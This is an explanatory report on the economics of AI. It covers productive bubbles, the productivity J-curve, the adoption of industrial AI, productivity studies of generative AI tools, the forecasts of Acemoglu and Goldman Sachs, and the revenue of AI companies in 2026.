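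*Productive Bubbles*, Janeway's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, treats the dot-com boom as productive because it helped build the physical internet and paid for hundreds of commercial experiments, including Amazon, which succeeded. In *The Necessity of Bubbles* (2022), Janeway argues that only governments and speculators will pay for a new network, because nobody can foresee what it will be worth. Both paid for the internet, with the US government financing its backbone until the end of 1994.

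Speculation might also help because innovators keep little of the value they create, so careful investors build too little. Harford (2025) sets out this argument in *Are bubbles good, actually?* but doubts that crowds afraid of missing out will choose the right things to build. The financial historian William Quinn told him that the railway bubble left Britain with a badly planned network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally.

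The telecoms boom also fits Janeway's second test less well than the dot-com boom does. Carriers borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars, so this was a credit boom as well as a share boom. Bondholders and equipment makers bore much of the loss, and the banking system survived. Reuters attributes the mild recession to large interest rate cuts and a swing in the government's budget worth 5.5% of national output. It argues that the low rates then fed the housing bubble, which would mean that some of the damage from the dot-com crash was delayed until 2008.

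Some of the investment was wasted. Communications of the ACM describes boom-era fibre that nobody connected to anything. Other fibre was useful, but building it early added to its cost. A carrier that spends $1 billion on a cable six years before anyone needs it, at an 8% annual cost of capital, has in effect paid about $1.6 billion for it. Waiting would also have let the carrier choose its routes with better information about demand.

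The usual list of productive bubbles is also selective. It includes railways and the internet because people later found them valuable, and it tends to omit booms in technologies that came to nothing. Even for the internet, the fair comparison is with a slower build-out in which carriers believed Odlyzko's figures. Traffic that doubled every year would still have justified a great deal of fibre, and Google and Amazon might have grown almost as fast without the extra fibre.

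## The productivity J-curve and early machine learning, 2012–2022

Solow's paradox returned in the 2010s with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly contest to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best programs were wrong about 5% of the time, slightly less often than people. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments.

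Productivity growth, meanwhile, had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 mostly rich countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a set of slides for a talk in Australia. Australia's labour productivity grew 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021.

### Four explanations for slow growth

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, considers four explanations for the paradox. The first is that AI was less useful than enthusiasts believed. The second is that statisticians missed some of the gains, such as the value of free apps. The third is that a few firms captured the gains, while others wasted money trying to take those gains from them. The fourth is that the gains are delayed, because firms need time and complementary investment to benefit from a new technology.

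The three economists saw some merit in each explanation but thought delay mattered most, because the most impressive kinds of machine learning had not yet spread widely. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports them on this, reporting that only 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Syverson's findings on free online services made mismeasurement seem a less likely explanation.

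Delay also resolves the apparent contradiction between slow productivity growth and optimism about AI, because the growth figures reflected technologies firms were already using, while the optimism concerned what they would use later. The weak figures of 2017 were therefore not proof that AI had failed. False hopes remained a possible explanation, though, because a technology that was never going to raise productivity would have looked the same at that point.

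### How hidden investment distorts the figures

Statisticians count a robot that a factory buys as part of national output, but they usually don't count the work the factory's own engineers do to reorganise its data and retrain its staff. If the engineers spend a year on this work, their wages appear as a cost with no matching output, so the factory seems to produce less with the same labour. Once the new system works, the factory produces more, and because nobody recorded the system as capital, the extra output looks like a jump in productivity.

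In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned this into a model of total factor productivity. Ordinary growth accounting measures its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, weighted by their shares of income, from the growth of output. If firms also make hidden investments worth a fraction *h* of counted output, measured output growth is too low by *h* × growth in hidden investment.

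The hidden output must also be somebody's income. Wages are already in the figures, so the extra income belongs to the owners of capital, and capital's share should be larger by *h*. If hidden capital grows at the same rate as other capital, the official calculation has subtracted too little, by *h* × growth in capital. Putting the two corrections together gives:

true productivity growth = measured productivity growth + *h* × (growth in hidden investment − growth in capital)

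Suppose hidden investment is worth 10% of counted output and grows 12% a year, while capital grows 4%. Official figures understate productivity growth by 0.1 × (12 − 4) = 0.8 percentage points a year. If growth in hidden investment later slows to 1% while capital growth stays at 4%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.3 points a year. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate, even if firms are still spending heavily on things statisticians don't count.

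### One firm over ten years

Consider a firm whose only counted input is labour costing $10 million a year. Its true productivity rises by one point a year. In years 2 to 5, some of its workers build a machine-learning system worth $6 million in total. For simplicity, the system never wears out, and each year it provides services worth 20% of its value.

| Year | Hidden investment ($ million) | Hidden capital at start of year ($ million) | Counted output ($ million) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
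|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 9.1 | 91 | 101 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 84 | 102 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8.9 | 89 | 103 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10.4 | 104 | 104 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 11.8 | 118 | 105 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 11.9 | 119 | 106 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 12.0 | 120 | 107 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 12.1 | 121 | 108 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 12.2 | 122 | 109 |

In year 4 the firm has $3 million of hidden capital, which provides services worth $0.6 million and brings its true inputs to $10.6 million. At a productivity of 103 it produces $10.9 million, but $2 million of that is new hidden capital. Statisticians see $8.9 million of output from $10 million of labour, and conclude that productivity is 11% lower than in year 1.

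Measured productivity then rises 40% between years 3 and 6, while true productivity rises only 3%. Most of the apparent boom is the return on unrecorded investment. From year 7 both grow at the same rate, although the measured level stays too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

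Official statistics don't capture hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from what investors pay for companies. Suppose a company has $100 million of ordinary assets and $20 million of research that still has value. If investors value the company at $150 million, they seem to think the research is worth $50 million, or $2.50 for each dollar of research in the accounts. The method treats the extra $1.50 as hidden investment that accompanied the research, such as staff training and the cost of disrupting the business while it adapted.

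One company's share price could be wrong for many reasons, so the method averages over American listed companies. In the first version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) used data from 1961 to 2017 and found that a dollar of research capital was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on which other factors they controlled for, while a dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly one dollar.

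They had no similar company data for software and hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar. This was somewhat below the estimate of about $12 that Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had published in 2002, which had a margin of error from about $4 to $20. The table gives the results from the 2018 version.

| Type of investment | Market value per dollar | True productivity level compared with the official one |
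|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $1.85–2.98, estimated | Almost the same |
| Software | $10, assumed | 18.2% higher at the start of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 4.4% higher at the end of 2016 |

Research spending barely distorts measured productivity growth because firms have increased it steadily for decades, so the uncounted output and uncounted capital roughly cancel out. Software investment grew much faster than the existing stock of capital, and the gap was still widening in 2017. Hardware was further along its J-curve. Investment in it had slowed, so by 2016 official figures were overstating productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

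The estimated combined effect by the end of 2017 fell from 22% in the 2018 version to 15.9% in the version published in 2021. This revision shows how sensitive the result is, but it depends even more on the assumption that each dollar of software and hardware went with $10 of market value. If the figure were $4, hidden investment would be $3 per dollar instead of $9, and the original 22% would shrink to about 7%. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stayed the same for decades.

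### What the estimates don't explain

Hidden investment in computers does not explain the slow productivity growth of the 2010s. In the 2018 version, measured productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–17. With the hidden investment added, it fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a larger drop. Firms had also been building a lot of hidden capital in the 1990s, so the correction raises growth more in the earlier period than in the later one.

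AI investment was probably too small to account for the slowdown in American output growth before 2017. Output grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, which was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26 to $39 billion in 2016, so each recorded dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded spending alongside it to account for the missing $107 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when firms had invested far less in AI.

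Even for 2017, this comparison overstates how much of the slow growth the J-curve explains. Hidden spending that stays at $107 billion a year lowers the level of measured output, but it reduces growth only in the year it begins. To slow growth by the same amount every year, it would have to rise by another $107 billion each year. The J-curve was therefore more useful as a prediction about AI in the 2020s than as an explanation of the decade before.

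### Could any result disprove it?

A sceptic can object that the theory fits any outcome, since rising productivity would count as evidence that the technology works and flat productivity as evidence that firms are still investing.

But hidden investment costs money, so researchers can look for the spending. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys did this in *Unveiling the J-curve*, using records of transactions between Belgian businesses to see what firms spent on software, research, design, training and organisation. They found a firm-level J-curve without relying on share prices. Applying the theory also doesn't produce a J-curve everywhere, as the result for research shows, and the economists who proposed it couldn't use it to explain away the productivity slowdown after 2004.

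The weakness of the J-curve explanation is that it sets no limit on how long the dip in measured productivity can last. On the 2018 estimates, the dip from software began in the 1990s and had not ended more than twenty years later. Someone defending AI could argue that its dip might last just as long.

Two results would still count heavily against the theory as applied to AI. The first is that spending on AI slows, so that hidden investment grows more slowly than the hidden capital already built, yet measured productivity growth fails to pick up over the next several years. By then firms should be benefiting from their earlier investment, and new hidden investment could not explain the weak growth. The second is that firms that adopted AI early end up no more productive than similar firms that waited. Under a test proposed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a technology does not count as general-purpose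 at a given moment unless its adopters are building sizeable hidden capital.

### Bubbles in the share prices

Investors sometimes pay for capital that doesn't exist, so estimating hidden capital from share prices can overstate it. This method would have counted most of eToys's value in 1999 as useful know-how. The 2018 paper's year-by-year estimates show the same problem on a larger scale, since the apparent value of a dollar of research rose and fell with the stock market.

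Using several decades of data reduces the effect of any one bubble, but it doesn't correct for monopoly power. Investors will also pay extra for a company that can overcharge its customers, even if it has built nothing new, and the method would count that extra value as hidden capital.

The Belgian data are better in this respect because they are based on what firms spent. However, a failed attempt to retrain a sales department can cost as much as a successful one, and a statistician who counted both as investment would overstate true output.

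### Precedents that succeeded

Much of the case for patience with AI rests on steam, electricity and computers, which all had disappointing results at first and succeeded later. These three are a biased sample, because historians study them for their eventual success.

Suppose 20 promising technologies have been on the market for ten years without raising productivity, and four eventually do. At year ten, the chance that a given technology would succeed was only 20%. Someone who looks back only at the four will find a long delay in every case and may conclude that a delay is a normal stage on the way to success, even though the other 16 also went ten years without raising productivity.

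Technologies that fell short of expectations are easy to forget. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power still isn't cheap. An example from AI is the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies spent heavily on them and on specialized computers to run them, but the market for those computers collapsed in 1987.

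Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI should be compared only with inventions that meet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, which an observer can check early. Expert systems would probably have failed the criterion of steady improvement, because they were hard to extend and maintain. By 2022 machine learning had a much better record of improvement, though its use in business was still limited.

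This reply makes AI's success seem more likely, but it would be more convincing if someone had drawn up the criteria in advance, because people who apply them to steam or electricity today already know how those technologies turned out. The precedents show that a technology can recover from a long delay, but not how often this happens, and they are even weaker evidence of how long AI's delay should last.

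### A dip in American factories

The J-curve should be visible inside individual firms. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, looked for it with the US Census Bureau. They used a compulsory survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and separate records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021. The surveys came before ChatGPT, so the AI they covered was machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar tools.

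They scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used, then estimated the effect of a score one standard deviation higher, which is a sizeable difference. Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, those with the higher score had 1.3% lower total factor productivity. Firms that adopted AI between 2012 and 2017 also lost about 2% compared with their own earlier performance.

A third method gives a loss of 44%, but this figure needs more careful interpretation. Well-run plants may adopt AI first, which would hide some of the productivity loss. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this obstacle scored only about 0.08 standard deviations higher on AI use, and the estimates imply that they were about 5% less productive. If AI caused the whole difference, raising AI use by a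 full standard deviation, about twelve times as much, would compound the loss to 44%.

Any other difference between the two groups gets magnified in the same way. The team checked for such differences by looking at workshops that make small custom orders, where having AI expertise did not lead to more use of AI. Productivity there hardly differed between the two groups, as expected if AI is the cause. But the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, and many of these had little digital data for AI to learn from. The losses of 1 or 2% are a better guide to the typical plant.

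The evidence for a recovery is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew 0.8% more, revenue 0.5% more and output per worker 0.3% more. The gain in output per worker is about a sixth of the 2% loss in the same group of firms, so on average most of the lost productivity had not come back by 2021. The figures also leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The extra growth in output per worker was close to 2% for the very youngest firms and fell to zero for firms about 45 years old.

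McElheran and colleagues think the dip in productivity was a real loss and not just a failure to count investment. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of disruption on the factory floor. At plants at least 25 years old, managers also dropped practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. Dropping these practices explains roughly half of the productivity these older plants lost.

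This supports the idea that AI's economic benefits take time to appear, but it only partly fits the ten-year example. The output of the firm in that example never really fell, because its workers were building an asset that later earned back its cost. A factory that stops consulting its workers may lose output without building any such asset.

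## The first three years of generative AI, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two years later it reported more than 300 million weekly users. By then, forecasts of how much generative AI would raise productivity over a decade ranged from less than 1% to about 16%. Many of the claims people still repeat about AI's economic value date from this period, when the evidence consisted of a few surveys and experiments and some very rough calculations.

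### Faster than the personal computer?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, ran the first nationally representative survey of how Americans used generative AI at work and at home. They questioned more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. To compare generative AI with computers, they copied the wording of a 1984 government survey that asked people whether they used a computer for their job. People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, but a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address found nearly the same use of ChatGPT.

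The comparison also needs a starting date for each technology. Bick and his colleagues chose the first mass-market product.

| Technology | Starting point | Years later | Adults using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 3 | 20% |
| Internet | Opened to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 2 | 20% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2 | 40% |

Adoption rates at work were much closer. About 27% of workers used AI for their jobs in 2024, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984.

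Other starting dates are defensible. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, would make 1984 the computer's seventh year and AI's lead much larger. But counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to a language model, would make 2024 AI's fourth year and put it slightly behind the computer at work. No reasonable date changes the result outside work, where 34% of adults used AI in 2024 and only 5% had used a computer in 1984. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565, while ChatGPT was free and ran on machines people already owned, so AI's fast spread is weaker evidence of how much people valued it.

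Generative AI has since overtaken the early pace of computer adoption at work too. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45% of workers used it by May 2026. Computers took until about 1993 to reach that share, twelve years after the IBM PC's release.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that the 40% figure made AI sound more important than it was, because AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers come from the St. Louis Fed's early summary of the survey, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). If AI made people 25% more productive during those hours, labour productivity would rise by only 0.1 to 0.9%.

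That objection is still partly valid. By 2026, more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but very few tasks had most of the people who did them using it. By workers' own estimates, AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026).

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The 18% figure gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart, and the 78% figure includes everyone at a firm that has adopted AI, even if few of them use it.

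### The 45-year lag

People who expect a long wait for AI's benefits sometimes cite *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these dates from how use of each technology grew in each country. Use usually grows quickly at first and then levels off, so the shape of the curve suggests how long the technology has been there. In their 2008 draft, they estimated from shipping records that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813 and that Nigeria did in 1959.

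The 45-year average therefore includes many poor countries that got a technology long after it was invented. It also measures when a technology arrived, which can be decades before it raises productivity. For these reasons, it is not a useful forecast for AI in the United States.

Newer technologies have also spread faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found average lags of 14 years for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. In the 2008 draft, the lag was about 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. If that trend had continued from the personal computer, which Fink and his colleagues date to 1973, the lag would have reached zero for anything invented after about 2006. The trend has to flatten at some point, but slow arrival is unlikely to be the main delay in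 realizing AI's economic value.

### Customer support and office work

The best-known workplace study of the period, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents received the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

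Customer-support agents with access to an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. The gain was 34% for novices and the least skilled, and almost zero for the most experienced. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so beginners probably picked up some of those agents' know-how by using it.

A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), fits this pattern. The lowest-rated fifth of support agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the highest-rated fifth.

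*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 graduates short office writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher for quality. However, the tasks were self-contained and needed no knowledge of a particular company or client.

AI could also make people worse at some tasks. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 did much better on most tasks. But on one task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

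### Programmers

Researchers at GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that this one short exercise had produced the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered.

Larger trials in real companies found smaller gains. Cui and colleagues combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and estimated that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) quotes an earlier report from the same research, which found increases of 13 to 22% at Microsoft and 8 or 9% at Accenture. All of these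 figures count packages of code changes, which vary in size and usefulness.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects to which they regularly contributed. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

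These developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to learn from AI than a new support agent did. The sample was also small, and the increase in task time could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The most lasting result may be how badly the developers judged their own speed, because much other evidence on AI relies on people's own estimates of the time it saves them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the new one, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they left out tasks they did not want to do without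 it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to two hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI to try to account for this. That is well below GitHub's figure, but it applies to the tools of late 2025. Developers were only starting to hand whole tasks to AI agents then, and some ran several at once, which makes the hours spent on each task hard to measure.

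The 2025 slowdown and the 56% are therefore both poor guides to programming in 2026. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity. A typical study used five. They conclude that coding assistants can help but that no single figure holds across settings.

### Why Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs disagreed

In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once it was in wide use, which compounds to about 16%. A year later, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years.

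Acemoglu's method rests on a standard result in growth theory. If a task makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2%. The calculation for AI needs four numbers:

- AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average of the 40% from Noy and Zhang's experiment and the 14% from customer support.
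- Labour is about 57% of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55%, because the experiments had covered tasks that were fairly easy for AI to learn.

The table shows how the 0.7% changes with more optimistic assumptions, chosen here only for illustration.

| Assumption changed | Gain over ten years |
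|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI can affect 40% of the economy instead of 19.9% | 1.4% |
| Firms use AI for 80% of those tasks instead of 23% | 2.5% |
| AI saves 50% of labour costs instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| All three | 9.1% |

The 23% has the most room to rise and is the weakest of the four numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that most firms could not justify the cost of building a system for tasks such as inspecting ingredients in a bakery. A language model needs much less customisation, and a firm can start with a cheap subscription.

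Goldman Sachs thought AI could automate about a quarter of American work, not much more than Acemoglu's 19.9%. They disagreed mainly about how much labour AI would save in that work. Goldman's 16% gain in output per hour means producing the same output in 14% fewer hours, so AI would have to save more than half of the labour in that quarter. Acemoglu's figures imply a saving of only about 6% (0.23 × 0.27) in the work AI could affect.

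Other forecasts fall in between. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put more optimistic numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over a decade. Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania, whose work Wells summarises, expects AI to raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035.

Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, though the evidence is weak. His assumptions imply that AI would save about 1.2% of all labour after ten years, but workers were already reporting savings of 2.2% in early 2026. They may be overestimating, as METR's developers did, and some may not use the saved time productively. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, which could matter more than cheaper office work. Goldman's forecast is harder to judge this early because its ten-year period begins only once AI is widely adopted, but the reported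 2.2% is still far below its 14%.

### Sequoia's missing revenue

Even a large productivity gain from AI might not repay investors. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in September 2023 how much revenue AI would need to repay them, and did so again in June 2024.

Cahn started from Nvidia's run-rate revenue, which mostly came from AI chips. He doubled it to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as buildings and electricity, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. He then subtracted a deliberately generous guess at actual AI revenue.

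| $ billion | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's run-rate revenue | 50 | 150 |
| Cost including the rest of the data centre | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue needed | 200 | 600 |
| Assumed AI revenue | 75 | 100 |
| Gap | 125 | 500 |

Cahn compares the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's chips with AI revenue for a single year. If the chips last four years, the $600 billion needed is $150 billion a year, and the gap in the first year is only $50 billion. But if companies keep buying $150 billion of chips every year, by the fourth year they will have four sets to pay for and will need $600 billion a year. Cahn's figure therefore overstated the gap in 2024 but was a reasonable warning about where the spending would lead.

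The 50% margin also doubles the revenue required, since companies could break even on $300 billion. The calculation leaves out money that companies earn from AI indirectly, for example when Facebook uses it to choose better advertisements for its users.

Cahn expected that if the chips turned out to be a bad purchase, investors would bear most of the losses and start-ups would gain from cheaper computing, much as railway passengers and internet companies had gained from earlier overbuilding. He did not predict that AI would fail. AI revenue has grown several-fold since 2024, but spending has grown too. Wells reported that big technology companies planned to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026.

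### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In the summer of 2025 Project NANDA, a group at MIT, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite spending $30 to $40 billion on it. The figure spread quickly, usually as the claim that 95% of company AI pilots had failed, and journalists partly blamed it for a fall in technology shares that August.

The evidence was thin. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these samples was random, and five per cent of 52 organisations is only two or three.

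The headline also misdescribed the result. The 95% applied to AI tools built or adapted for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the roughly 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded, which is not an unusual rate for new business software.

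The same report found that 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that employees at more than 90% of companies used their own chatbot accounts for work. Any time those employees saved would not have counted as a return. The researchers also looked for results about six months after a pilot, which is very early if firms need years to reorganise. NANDA was itself developing technology for connecting AI agents, the kind of product its report recommended.

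Better surveys support the more modest claim that most firms have seen little gain so far. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In a survey at the end of 2025, American finance chiefs reported little or no productivity gain over the previous year, and most expected only modest gains in the next. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues gave similar answers.

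A project can still pay off without showing up at that level. A tool that costs $1 million a year and saves $3 million is an excellent investment, but it would raise the profits of a company that makes $2 billion a year in profit by only 0.1%.

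## What AI companies earn in 2026

Most firms still report little gain from AI, but they are spending far more on it. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, up from less than $18 billion in all of 2025.

Anthropic's figures come from its filings with US regulators before it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes revenue of $16,286 million for the first half of 2026 and $16,956 million for the third quarter, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, puts revenue for all of 2025 at $4,585 million. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

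OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from leaks and from what it tells investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue grew nearly 50% from the previous quarter.

| $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
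| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | about 6.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Latest run-rate revenue | 81 (end of October) | about 50 (end of November) |

Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's run-rate revenue hardly changed in October and November and ended about 20% below the company's target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

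The cloud companies' AI revenue is harder to measure. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39% on a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue doubled (Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). But those figures include ordinary storage and computing, and Amazon doesn't say how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic.

### What a run rate measures

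Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. If a company sells $1 billion in July, $2 billion in August and $3 billion in September, multiplying the quarter's $6 billion by four gives a run rate of $24 billion, while multiplying September's sales by 12 gives $36 billion.

To estimate its annual revenue, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. By Ehsan's calculation, this gave about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, while annualised third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. The $81 billion figure fairly measures the company's current size if customers keep spending at October's rate, but one busy month can inflate it.

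OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) says that in October OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. A Chinese business article, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) ("OpenAI is trapped in growth"), describes the earlier figure, $70 billion, as a year-end forecast. A forecast seems more likely than a current run rate, because third-quarter revenue annualises to only $40 billion.

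### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a software firm pays $100 for a coding tool. The toolmaker pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, and Anthropic pays Amazon $35 for computing. The three sellers report $195 of revenue between them, but the customer spent only $100.

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, and Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that money becomes other companies' revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that these three companies are therefore paid twice, once for the computing and once through a fee on the sale.

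Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends some of the money they invest on their cloud services. It is hard to know how much it would spend there without their investment. Adding Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's is reasonably safe, since neither is a major customer of the other, but also adding the cloud companies' revenue would overstate what customers pay for AI.

### Who pays

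Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra's account of the filing. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of about $230 each.

Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 79% came from usage charges, which are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A coding agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes half a million while working through a large program would cost $50 before any discounts. One programmer who runs several agents all day can therefore spend more than hundreds of occasional chatbot users combined.

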